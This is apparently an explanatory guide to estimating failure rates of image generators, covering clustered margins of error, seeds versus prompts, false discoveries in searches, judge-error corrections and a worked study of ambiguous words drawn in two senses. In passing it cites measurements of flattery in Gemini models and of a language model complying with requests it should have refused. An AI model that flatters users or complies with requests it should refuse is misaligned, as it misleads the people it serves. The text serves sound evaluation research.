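Rassin and colleagues tested ambiguous words on DALL-E 2 by making 12 images for each of 17 prompts. Five prompts produced a double image all 12 times. The other twelve did so 11, 11, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 7, 7, 7 and 6 times. In total, 164 of the 204 images (80.4%) were double images.

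The textbook formula for the standard error of a share, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

√(F × (1 − F) / n) = √(0.804 × 0.196 / 204) = 0.028.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5 points either way. But the formula assumes 204 independent images, and images from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. The prompt "A fan at a hot sports event" would probably produce a double image on the thirteenth try too, so that image would add little information.

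The alternative is to treat each prompt as one observation. The 17 per-prompt rates have a standard deviation of 17.4 points, so the standard error of their average is 17.4 / √17 = 4.2 points. With so few observations, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.12, and the margin is about 9 points. The rate for prompts like these therefore lies between 71% and 89%.

Neither margin repairs the selection of the prompts, since both apply only to words already known to cause trouble.

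Statisticians summarise the loss of information with the design effect. If each prompt has R images, and ρ measures how alike their verdicts are (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), then

design effect = 1 + (R − 1) × ρ.

For the 17 prompts, ρ is about 0.117 and the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.117 = 2.3. The 204 images therefore estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 89 independent images would.

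That correlation is probably low because of how the researchers chose the prompts. A less selected set would include many prompts that never fail, and all the images from each of those would get the same judgment. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 language models, five times each. On average, a model solved 79.7% of the problems either all five times or never. The typical ρ was 0.744, and margins of error that ignored it were about half as wide as they should have been.

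Even a low correlation between responses to the same prompt can make margins of error much too narrow when each prompt is repeated many times. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. With ρ at 0.171, the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and the published margins of error were about 2.3 times too narrow.

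Prompts can also be variants of one another. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the standard error for a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. Treating each question and its translations as one group nearly doubled the standard error. Quaye and colleagues kept 28 variants of each human prompt, so it is likewise safer to treat each human prompt and its variants as one group.

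A cluster bootstrap handles all these cases without a special formula. A program resamples the prompts by drawing 17 at random from the 17, allowing repeats and keeping all 12 images with each, and then calculates the failure rate. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only 17 prompts, the interval is slightly too narrow. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) used 2,000 of these resamples to test six commercial image tools. *evalci* (2026) is a free Python library for grouped and paired calculations of this kind.

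### What a change of seed can and cannot show

Researchers who report uncertainty for image generators often measure only the variation across seeds. *Images Talk Back* (2026) ran the 553 GenEval prompts with six seeds each and reported a standard deviation across seeds of 0.33 points. *WISE* (2025), a benchmark of world knowledge, reran some generators with five seeds and found narrow intervals and stable rankings. These checks show that rerunning the same prompts would give nearly the same score.

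Repeating a test with different seeds doesn't show how the score would change with different prompts. If a generator always succeeded on 80% of prompts and always failed on the rest, changing the seed would never change its score on a fixed set of prompts. But its score on a fresh random set of 553 prompts would have a standard error of 1.7 points, five times the seed variation in that study.

Changing only the random seed can reverse a close ranking. In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) generated one image for each of 1,000 photo captions with each of three seeds. On the DSG questions, PixArt-Sigma led Stable Diffusion XL by 90.5 to 89.7 with one seed and trailed it by 90.0 to 90.4 with another. They consider a metric less trustworthy if its rankings change like this, but two generators less than a point apart could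 swap places even under a perfect judge.

Some of the variation comes from the judge. When Zhang and Wan brightened each pixel of an image by one step out of 255, too little for anyone to see, the image's DSG score changed by 3.1 points on average and by up to 50.

When measuring a failure rate, it is best to give each prompt its own random seeds. If all the prompts share an unlucky seed, a margin of error calculated from the prompts won't include that seed's effect.

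For comparing two generators, the tester should use the same prompts for both and work with the difference on each prompt. If the two scores have standard errors A and B, and the per-prompt scores have correlation r, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√(A² + B² − 2 × r × A × B).

With standard errors of 2 points each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 2.0 points, against 2.8 if the tester ignores the pairing.

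### Dividing a budget between new prompts and new seeds

The uncertainty of a failure rate has two sources. Let B be the variance of the true failure rates between prompts, and W the average variance between images of the same prompt. With N prompts and R images of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

(B + W / R) / N.

Adding seeds shrinks only the W part, while adding prompts shrinks both the B and W parts. For the ambiguous words, B is about 0.019 and W is about 0.141. The table shows the results expected from 204 images if new prompts behaved like the old ones.

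| Prompts | Images per prompt | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 12 | 9.0 points |
| 51 | 4 | 6.5 points |
| 102 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| 204 | 1 | 5.5 points |

Even an unlimited number of images from the original 17 prompts would leave a margin of error of about 7 points. If additional prompts take no extra resources, generating one image per prompt always gives the most precise estimate for a given number of images. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for language models.

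Good prompts are rarely free, because someone has to write and check them. If a new prompt costs c_p and a new image, including its judging, costs c_g, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of images per prompt as

R = √((W / B) × (c_p / c_g)).

For the ambiguous words, W / B is about 7.6. The best number of images per prompt is then about 3 if a checked prompt takes as much effort as one image, and about 9 if it takes as much as ten. In the programming test, W / B was only 0.28, so five runs per problem would be worthwhile only if a new problem took about 88 times as much effort as a run. A tester is better off estimating B and W from a small pilot than borrowing either ratio.

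The pilot needs at least two images per prompt, because a failure in a single image could come from either a hard prompt or an unlucky seed. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three.

Sometimes the tester runs out of new material, for instance because a language has only so many ambiguous nouns. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) addresses this problem for MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. About 80% of the variance came from the choice of questions, so its plan adds questions first, then new wordings once the questions run out. Someone testing an image generator could likewise use every noun on the list before adding a second sentence frame.

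If the prompts are the whole population, B no longer matters. Grimal and colleagues ran every ordered pair from their list of 24 objects, so their average over pairs has no sampling error from the choice of prompts. The remaining uncertainty comes from the seeds, and generating more images is the only way to reduce it.

### When no image fails

The formulas above give a margin of zero when a test finds no failures, which is wrong. If n independent images all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 / n. For 200 prompts with five images each, that limit is 0.3% if the images are independent, but 1.5% if images from the same prompt always pass or fail together.

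A test that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence about rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how weak for language model safety tests with 520 prompts. A clean result is about 14 times more likely if the failure rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times more likely if the rate is 0.05% than if it is 0.1%. Showing that a mistake occurs in less than one image in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent images without a failure.

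### How a cut-off creates false discoveries

A search program usually uses a cut-off to decide whether each combination of words is a problem. FailureAtlas generates 25 images per combination and flags the combination if fewer than 80% of the judge's answers match the prompt. An object alone gets one answer per image, so it is flagged if 19 or fewer images are correct. The table gives the chance of being flagged for different true success rates, assuming the images are independent.

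| True success rate | Chance that the program flags it |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 85% | 16% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 75% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.8% |

An object with a true success rate of 85% should pass, but the program will flag it about one time in six. The program will also miss more than a third of the objects with a true success rate of 75%.

These chances matter because searches are large. FailureAtlas visited over a million combinations for SDXL Turbo. If each of a million combinations had one pass-or-fail answer per image and a true success rate of 90%, the program would report about 33,000 error slices, all of them false. At a true success rate of 85%, it would report about 161,000. Most real combinations have two or three answers per image, which changes the exact chances, but a large search would still report many false error slices.

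For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the program flagged 162 of the 758 plain objects. If every object that should have passed had a true success rate of 90%, about 21 of the 162 would have been flagged by chance. Many of the objects that should have passed probably have a higher success rate, so the real number may be lower.

Chen and colleagues justify using 25 images by showing that further images change success rates by less than 0.6 points on average. But a small average change doesn't mean that the rate for any single combination is precise. If the true success rate is 85%, the standard error with 25 images is 7 points, enough to move the measured rate across the cut-off.

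The simplest remedy is to retest the flagged combinations with new seeds. If 900,000 of a million combinations have a true success rate of 90% and the other 100,000 have one of 50%, the first round flags about 30,000 of the good ones and nearly all of the bad ones, so 23% of the flagged combinations are false alarms. If the program then generates 25 new images for each flagged combination and applies the same cut-off, only about 1,000 of the good ones remain, or 1% of the list. The retest needs only 13% as many images as the first round.

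The new images also give a fairer estimate of how bad each failure is. A combination with a true success rate of 85% enters the list only if it scores 76% or less, so the first score of any such combination on the list understates its true rate. The tester should therefore calculate the final rate from the retest alone.

*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) applied this check to language models. When an altered maths problem caused a failure, it ran that problem five more times. The failure rate stayed high, so luck didn't explain the results.

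Borderline combinations are harder to remove. With a true success rate of 85%, 16% of them fail a second round of 25 images as well, and about 7% would fail a round of 100. A tester who wants to limit the share of false entries can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method from statistics:

1. For each combination, calculate the chance of getting at least that many wrong images if its true success rate were exactly 80%. This is its p-value.
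2. Rank the combinations from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Choose the share of false entries to accept, such as 10%. The limit for each combination is its rank, divided by the number of combinations tested, times that share.
4. Find the last combination whose p-value is within its limit. Keep it and every combination ranked above it.

Here is an invented retest of ten combinations with 25 new images each.

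| Rank | Wrong images | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.0015 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.017 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.047 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.109 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.220 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.383 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.766 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.902 | 0.10 |

The procedure keeps the first five, while the simple cut-off would have kept eight. If the tests are independent, on average at most 10% of the entries on lists made this way will be false. The count of tests has to include every combination examined in that round, even those that passed, so for the first round of a search it includes all million combinations.

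Fresh seeds only remove bad luck. If the judge can't recognise a shuttlecock, it will reject the new pictures of one as well.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe how a judge goes wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures, and its specificity is the share of correct images that it passes. Suppose a generator fails on 5% of images, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. Out of 10,000 images, the judge would sort them like this:

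| | Marked as failures | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Correct images | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 825 | 9,175 | 10,000 |

The observed failure rate is 8.25% instead of 5%, and only 350 of the 825 images marked as failures (42%) are real failures. This happens because there are many more correct images than failures to misjudge.

The same reasoning works backwards. If F is the true rate, the observed rate is the failures that the judge catches plus the correct images that it rejects:

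observed rate = F × sensitivity + (1 − F) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms with F gives

observed rate = F × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity,

and solving for F gives

F = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.0825 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0325 / 0.65 = 5%.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, a 1978 method from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models that judge other models, and comes with published code. The paper defines sensitivity for correct answers rather than failures, so using its formulas for a failure rate requires swapping sensitivity and specificity.

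In practice, nobody knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly. The tester estimates them from images that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. If there are n judged images, and people have separately labelled a failures and b correct images, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[O(1 − O)/n + F² × Se(1 − Se)/a + (1 − F)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/b] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where O is the observed rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity.

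With 10,000 judged images and 100 labels each for correct and faulty images, the corrected rate in the example is 5% with a margin of 6.3 points, which is too wide to be useful. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so labelling 900 correct images instead of 100 reduces the margin to 2.3 points. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how many images of each kind to label.

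The correction can give a negative rate. If the judge marks 4% of images as failures and its estimated specificity is 0.95, the formula gives −1.5%. Lee and colleagues set such values to zero. A negative rate is also a warning that the estimated specificity may be too low for these images, or that there may be too few labels.

### Combining human labels with machine labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the images, the judge labels the same sample, and the tester measures how far the judge is off on average:

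F = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − people's rate, on the labelled sample).

Suppose the judge marks 83 of 1,000 labelled images as failures and people mark 50. The judge's failure rate is 3.3 percentage points too high, so subtracting 3.3 points from its 8.25% rate on the large set gives about 5%.

A tuned version decides how much to rely on the judge. It starts from the human rate and adds only part of the judge's information:

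F = people's rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the labelled sample).

At λ = 0, this estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the plain method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the best λ, which is about 0.37 in the example. It also proves that the plain method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for large samples. For yes-or-no labels and a random labelled sample, no method is more precise than the tuned version.

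A tester can also choose which images people label. If they check 500 images that the judge marked as failures and 500 that it passed, the true rate is

F = O × (share of real failures among marked images) + (1 − O) × (share of real failures among passed images).

In the example, people would find real failures in about 42% of the marked images and 1.6% of the passed ones, which again gives an overall failure rate of 5%.

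The next table compares the methods using the variance formulas, with 1,000 human labels, 10,000 judged images, one image per prompt and an assumed true failure rate of 5%. The better judge has sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.99.

| Method | Margin with the judge above | Margin with the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.4 points | 0.9 points |
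| Prediction-powered inference | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Tuned version | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Half the labels on marked images, half on passed ones | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |

With the weaker judge, two of the methods do worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same in practice. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judge models they tested was good enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Improving the judge therefore helps far more than adding machine labels. In the example with the weaker judge, even an unlimited number of judged images would leave the tuned version's margin at about 1.2 points.

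An advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it still works if the labelled images have a different failure rate, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same. Suppose the labels come from an older, harder set of prompts on which 20% of images fail. On that set, the judge's rate is 2 points too low because missed failures outnumber false alarms. Prediction-powered inference would add those 2 points to the 8.25% and give 10.25%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would still give the true rate of 5%.

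But a judge's error rates often change with the generator. Suppose a second generator also fails on 5% of images, but its style lowers the judge's specificity to 0.90. The judge then marks 13% of its images as failures. If the tester corrects this figure using the judge's specificity on the first generator, the estimated failure rate is 12.3%, and the second generator appears to fail about two and a half times as often as the first.

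*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes an extreme case in which two language models answered biology questions. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The tuned version, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. No correction could do much here because the judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to only 1.09.

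Fiedler therefore recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, alongside the corrected rate. A report should also state whether the margin of error covers the choice of test items, the human labels, or both. For an image test, a bootstrap can cover both if each round resamples the prompts, keeping all of each prompt's images, as well as the labelled sample, and then repeats the whole correction.

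### Weighting prompts by use

A corrected rate still describes only the prompts behind it. If prompt number i makes up a share w_i of the requests that the tester cares about, and fails in a share f_i of its images, the failure rate for those requests is

F = w_1 × f_1 + w_2 × f_2 + … + w_N × f_N.

A template usually gives every combination the same weight, but people request some combinations more often than others. In Li and colleagues' counting test, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed on 25.0% of images for two objects, 56.7% for three, 70.8% for four, 76.7% for five and 83.3% for six. With equal weights, the failure rate is 62.5%. If 70% of real requests for two to six objects were for two, 15% for three, 8% for four, 4% for five and 3% for six, weighting by those shares would lower the rate to 37% for the same images.

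Both rates are correct. The first is useful to a developer who wants the generator to count correctly, and the second to one who wants to know how often customers see a mistake.

Reweighting makes the estimated failure rate less precise, because the result depends mostly on the few prompts with large weights. With the invented weights, a set of 500 prompts divided equally among the counts gives about the same precision as 190 unweighted prompts. If the tester knows how often each kind of prompt is used, sampling in that proportion from the start is better.

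A random sample of real requests does this automatically. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tried this for language models by running new models on a uniform sample of real conversations. In six of nine categories, these runs predicted the rate of misbehaviour after release better than deliberately difficult conversations did. Overall, they did not beat the simpler forecast that the new model would fail as often as the last one. A company that already has a reliable failure rate for its current generator should therefore use that rate as a baseline for the next one.

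Outsiders rarely have access to a company's logs. They can use public collections of prompts, like the Midjourney prompts that Simonen and colleagues searched, but those come from the users of one product at one time. Publishing the failure rate for each kind of prompt lets readers apply their own weights.

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of requests it describes gives the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this calculation for language models and warns that the result depends on the definition of failure. One model wrote gibberish more often, and the other more often complied with requests it should have refused, so their relative failure rates changed with the definition.

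### Why a search needs a separate random sample

The share of prompts that fail in a search can't be used as the model's failure rate, because the search picks prompts that are likely to fail. In *ProEval* (2026), a guided search for questions that GPT-5 would get wrong succeeded 18.9% of the time, while generating questions at random succeeded 5.1% of the time. The model and the type of question were the same, so the higher figure depends on how well the search works as well as how weak the model is.

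A tester can use a search to find a kind of failure, and then draw a separate random sample to measure how common it is. If the failure is rare, it is more efficient to sample the suspicious prompts heavily and correct for this afterwards. Suppose that 1% of a prompt population looks suspicious. The tester draws one image for each of 500 suspicious prompts and 500 others, and finds 250 failures in the first group and one in the second. The raw failure rate is 251 out of 1,000, or 25.1%. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives

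0.01 × (250/500) + 0.99 × (1/500) = 0.5% + 0.2% = 0.7%.

The single failure among the ordinary prompts accounts for more than a quarter of this estimate. Without it the rate would be 0.5%, and with two it would be 0.9%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same weakness when it made language models more likely to fail and reweighted the code they wrote. When the sample missed most kinds of failure, the estimated count was far too low, or far too high if the sample happened to include one rare failure. The ordinary prompts therefore need a large share of the sample, even though most of their images will be correct.

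## A worked case: words drawn in two senses at once

In 2022, Rassin and colleagues showed that DALL-E 2 could draw both meanings of an ambiguous word at once, but they used 17 hand-picked prompts, so they couldn't estimate how common this is. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same failure on a large scale, covering all four stages from generating the prompts to estimating a rate. It also reports a rate for every word and every generator, so readers can check how far to trust the results.

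### Choosing the words

Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, proposed ambiguous words with their most common meanings, then checked each other's lists. This gave 330 words with 765 meanings. Three linguists used four criteria to rate each meaning 0 (leave out), 1 (discuss) or 2 (keep).

| A meaning should be | Example that fails | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| In current use | "Hose", meaning men's leggings | Few people still use the word this way |
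| Possible to draw | "Well", as in "she sings well" | No picture shows an adverb |
| Distinct from the word's other meanings | "Cart", pushed by hand or pulled by a horse | These are two versions of one thing |
| Separate from the word's other meanings | "Orange", the fruit and the colour | A picture of the fruit nearly always shows the colour |

The last three words are Kaskov and colleagues' own examples. They also dropped "race" because generators often drew people of colour in racing clothes for it, and labelling those pictures as double meanings would have repeated the stereotype. The final list had 171 words.

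Some of the remaining words are still doubtful. "Heel" had the highest rate of double images, at 59.5%, presumably because a foot in a high-heeled shoe shows two kinds of heel. "Diamond" came second, at 57.4%, and its meanings include the gem and the rhombus, a common outline for a drawn gem. An illustrator asked for only one of these meanings could easily draw both, so many of these images may not be mistakes. A fifth criterion, that a normal picture of one meaning shouldn't often contain the other, would catch such words.

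### Labelling 94,050 images

Each prompt was a single word, such as "crane". Eleven open generators drew each of the 171 words with the same 50 seeds, producing 94,050 images.

People recruited through two crowdsourcing platforms labelled the images. To qualify, they had to answer at least 18 of 21 exam questions correctly, and about one in five of those who finished the exam did. For each image, they ticked every listed meaning they could see, or none. At least three people labelled each image. If fewer than 70% of them gave exactly the same answer, more people labelled it, up to nine, with a slightly lower threshold at the end. Altogether, 1,436 people gave 438,667 answers.

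They reached no consensus on 9,496 of 104,450 images, about one in ten. The total includes 10,400 images from later experiments with longer prompts. One difficult image for "bark" shows a cat-like animal emerging from a tree trunk. Cats don't bark, but Kaskov and colleagues suggest that the animal could remind people of a barking dog, which would justify counting the image as a double. A stricter tester could reasonably count a meaning only if the thing itself is visible.

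### How common double images were

The share of double images ranged from 2.9% to 7.0% across the generators and averaged 4.9%. If every disputed image were a double, the average could be as high as 14%.

The average depends heavily on a few words. Ten of the 171 words produced 39% of the double images, while about 40 produced none. The margin of error is about 1.3 points when each word is treated as one observation, compared with 0.14 points if all 94,050 images were independent.

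### Why 5% is not progress from 80%

Rassin and colleagues found double images 80.3% of the time. The two studies used very different prompts, even for the same words, so the difference between their results doesn't show that generators have almost stopped making this mistake.

| Word | Prompt in 2022 | Double images from DALL-E 2 | Double images from the bare word, 11 generators |
|---|---|---|---|
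| Fan | "A fan at a hot sports event" | 12 of 12 | 2.9% |
| Crane | "A crane carrying a heavy material, fish in the background" | 12 of 12 | 2.5% |
| Bow | "A gentleman with a bow in the forest" | 11 of 12 | 0.4% |
| Ruler | "A great ruler" | 8 of 12 | 0.3% |
| Date | "date" | 7 of 12 | 6.9% |

Most of the 2022 prompts add context that suggests the less common meaning. Without that context, nothing in the prompt steers the generator away from the meaning it draws most often. In a separate count of images for the bare word "bat", Kaskov and colleagues found the animal in 87.3% and Batman in 38.5%, but no baseball bats. The prompt that caused problems for DALL-E 2 mentioned a baseball stadium.

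"Date" is the only word in the table that had the same prompt in both studies. DALL-E 2 did much worse on it than the 11 newer generators did on average. The gap doesn't show progress over time, because in 2022 Stable Diffusion already produced fewer double images than DALL-E 2. Measuring progress would require running the 2022 prompts on the newer generators, or the 171 bare words on DALL-E 2.

### Counting only images that show the word

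CogView 4 had the fewest double images, but people saw none of the listed meanings in a quarter of its images. Kaskov and colleagues suggest that this may be why it had so few, since an image with no crane in it, for example, can't count as a double image.

A conditional rate tests that explanation by leaving out the images that show none of the meanings. If N is the share of images with no listed meaning and D is the share with two or more, then

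conditional duplication rate = D / (1 − N).

For CogView 4, this is 0.029 / (1 − 0.253) = 3.9%. The table shows the same calculation for all 11 generators, using the published figures.

| Generator | No listed meaning | Two or more meanings | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogView 4 | 25.3% | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 28.5% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 13.7% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
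| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 12.3% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.4% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 10.6% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| PixArt-Sigma | 25.6% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 9.9% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Kandinsky 3 | 11.9% | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| Playground 2.5 | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| PixArt-Alpha | 29.7% | 5.5% | 7.8% |

CogView 4 still has the lowest rate after the correction, so ignoring the prompt doesn't explain its lead. The correction affects PixArt-Alpha more, moving it from fourth worst to tied with Playground 2.5 for worst.

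A conditional rate can introduce its own bias, because it leaves out images where the word wasn't drawn, and those differ between generators. Suppose two generators each get 100 prompts with easy words and 100 with hard ones. When they draw the word, both double it 2% of the time for easy words and 10% of the time for hard ones. The first generator draws every word, so 12 of its 200 images are double, or 6%. The second draws all the easy words but only 20 of the hard ones, so 4 of its 120 images are double, or 3.3%. It looks almost twice as good only because it skipped most of the hard words. To avoid this, a tester can calculate the conditional rate for each word separately, then average over the words that both generators draw reasonably often.

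### A judge that loses to a constant answer

Kaskov and colleagues also tried to replace the human labellers with Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that can read images. The model reasoned about each image ten times, and they counted the image as a double only if all ten answers classified it as one. They tested four versions of the instructions. Three asked directly about each meaning and differed in how they used English and Russian. The fourth had the model list the objects in the picture before considering the meanings.

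All four versions agreed with people on about 92% of images. A judge that always answered "no duplication" would agree on about 95%, because double images are rare. The correlation between the model's answers and the human labels was only 0.25 to 0.27 for the direct versions and 0.37 for the fourth.

AUROC is more informative because it doesn't depend on how rare the failure is. Here it is the chance that a double image scores higher than an ordinary one. Suppose the score is the number of "double" answers out of ten, and two double images score 9 and 4 while three ordinary ones score 0, 2 and 6. There are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to pair a double image with an ordinary one. The 9 is higher than all three ordinary scores, and the 4 is higher than two of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half, so a judge that always gives the same answer gets 0.5.

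The direct versions scored 0.71 to 0.72, and the fourth scored 0.83. A method that needs much less compute did surprisingly well, scoring 0.77 with its best model. It used models similar to CLIP to measure how closely an image matches each meaning, and took the second-highest match as the score, since a double image should match two meanings.

Even a judge with an AUROC of 0.83 can give a misleading failure rate. For PixArt-Alpha, people marked 5.5% of images as doubles and the judge marked 9.6%, or about 96 out of 1,000. If the judge's 92% agreement with people also holds for this generator, people would have marked only about 36 of those 96 as doubles, and the judge would have missed about 19 others. The false alarms are likely due in part to the judge's instructions, which were to count meanings that were only implied, including through metaphors and visual puns.

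### What longer prompts changed

In another experiment, a language model expanded each bare word into 50 different prompts of one or two sentences. One prompt for "bass" described a fish leaping out of a lake at sunrise. PixArt-Alpha then drew one image from each prompt.

| PixArt-Alpha | Bare word | Expanded prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Double images, according to people | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Double images, according to the judge | 9.6% | 5.7% |
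| No listed meaning, according to people | 29.7% | 10.7% |
| Conditional rate, from the human labels | 7.8% | 5.6% |

Kaskov and colleagues conclude that expansion effectively reduces duplication. The human labels support this only weakly. The drop of half a point could easily be due to the choice of words, since the rate for expanded prompts alone has a margin of about 2 points. The drop was 41% according to the judge but 9% according to people, so a tester who relied on the judge would have greatly overestimated the benefit. The conditional rate fell by more than a quarter because PixArt-Alpha drew the word far more often when the prompt was longer.

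The effect probably varies a lot between words. With expanded prompts, 118 of the 171 words never produced a double image, but "cape" produced one in 84% of images, "spring" and "ghost" in 80%, and "ash" in 60%. These four words account for more than a third of all the double images. A longer description can include details that suit another meaning, such as flowers around a spring of water.

Expanding a prompt also fixes one meaning, which may not be the one the user intended. Someone who wanted a bass guitar could get a fish, and the test would count that as a success. A second experiment avoided this problem by starting from Russian words with only one meaning each. Russian has separate words for the game of cricket and the insect, but both become "cricket" in English, and many generators need an English translation. The experiment covered 37 meanings of 17 English words, with images from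 Playground 2.5.

Without expansion, half of the images showed a meaning the user hadn't asked for. Expanding the Russian text before translating it reduced this to 22%, and the share of images showing both meanings fell from 16.5% to 8.9%. For the Russian word for a spring of water, expansion reduced the share of images showing only the wrong meaning from 54% to 0%, but the share showing both meanings rose from 46% to 84%.

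### Two meanings added together

White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, suggest that double images occur because the text encoder represents an ambiguous word as a sum of its meanings, called a superposition. A translation program can work with such a sum because it eventually has to output one word. An image generator doesn't have to settle on one meaning, so both can influence the picture.

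They tested the two halves of this idea separately on Stable Diffusion and its CLIP encoder. First, they averaged the encodings of two unrelated prompts, such as "elephant" and "snow". Both things appeared in 41.5% of the images, only one in 55.2%, and neither in 3.3%. These figures cover only pairs already seen to work, so they show that a generator can draw both things from an averaged encoding, but not how often it does so for pairs in general. Similar things didn't separate as clearly, and averaging "cat" and "dog" gave a hybrid animal.

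Next, they looked for the separate meanings inside one word:

1. They wrote groups of three prompts, such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker".
2. They compared the encodings of "bat" in these prompts to find one direction for each meaning.
3. They took the encoding of "bat" in a new prompt, removed the part along the unwanted direction, and strengthened the part along the other.

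They could make the generator favour either the animal or the baseball bat by editing the encoding this way. Kaplan and colleagues later similarly replaced the encoding of an ambiguous word with a clean encoding of one meaning, and got the chosen meaning in 95% of cases.

These experiments are good evidence that the encoding affects which meaning appears, but they don't show that CLIP is the main cause. Stable Diffusion XL uses only CLIP encoders and has the second-lowest conditional rate of the 11 generators, while FLUX.1 schnell, which mainly uses T5, has a higher one. Other encoders may superpose meanings too, and the generators differ in many other ways. Training the same image model with two different encoders and comparing the results would be more informative.

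### When written words leak into the scene

Newer generators can write legible text in a picture, so they can also use a word twice by writing it and drawing what it means. If the prompt asks for a first-aid box with the label "SNACK BOX", the generator should write the label without changing the rest of the picture, but some generators also add food. Here too, a generator that writes text poorly is hard to assess, because a missing or garbled label may mean that it treated the words as something to draw instead of something to write.

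In *T2LSC-Bench*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) handled this by measuring leakage a second time on only the images with the exact text in the right place. They chose 50 subjects that normally carry writing and gave each subject three labels, one matching label as a control and two conflicting ones. They combined these with two kinds of scene, two kinds of instruction and two languages, for a total of 50 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,200 prompts for each of six generators.

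| | Matching label | Conflicting label |
|---|---|---|
| Text written correctly | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| Leakage in all images | 1.2% | 18.1% |
| Leakage in images with correct text | 1.3% | 18.2% |

The leakage rate among images with correct text is almost the same as the rate among all images, so bad spelling doesn't explain the leakage. Even for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which wrote the text correctly in only 59.2% of images, the leakage rate for conflicting labels was 21.9% among all images and 22.7% among those with correct text. Adding instructions against leakage cut the overall rate from 16.6% to 8.4%.

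People checked 420 of the judge's decisions, half of them images that it had marked as leaking. They confirmed 175 of the 210 marked images and found 7 missed cases among the other 210. The paper reports that the judge caught 96.2% of real leaks, but this figure applies to a sample in which half the images were marked. Across the whole test, the judge marked only about 12.5%. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives a true leakage rate of about

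0.125 × 175/210 + 0.875 × 7/210 = 10.4% + 2.9% = 13.3%,

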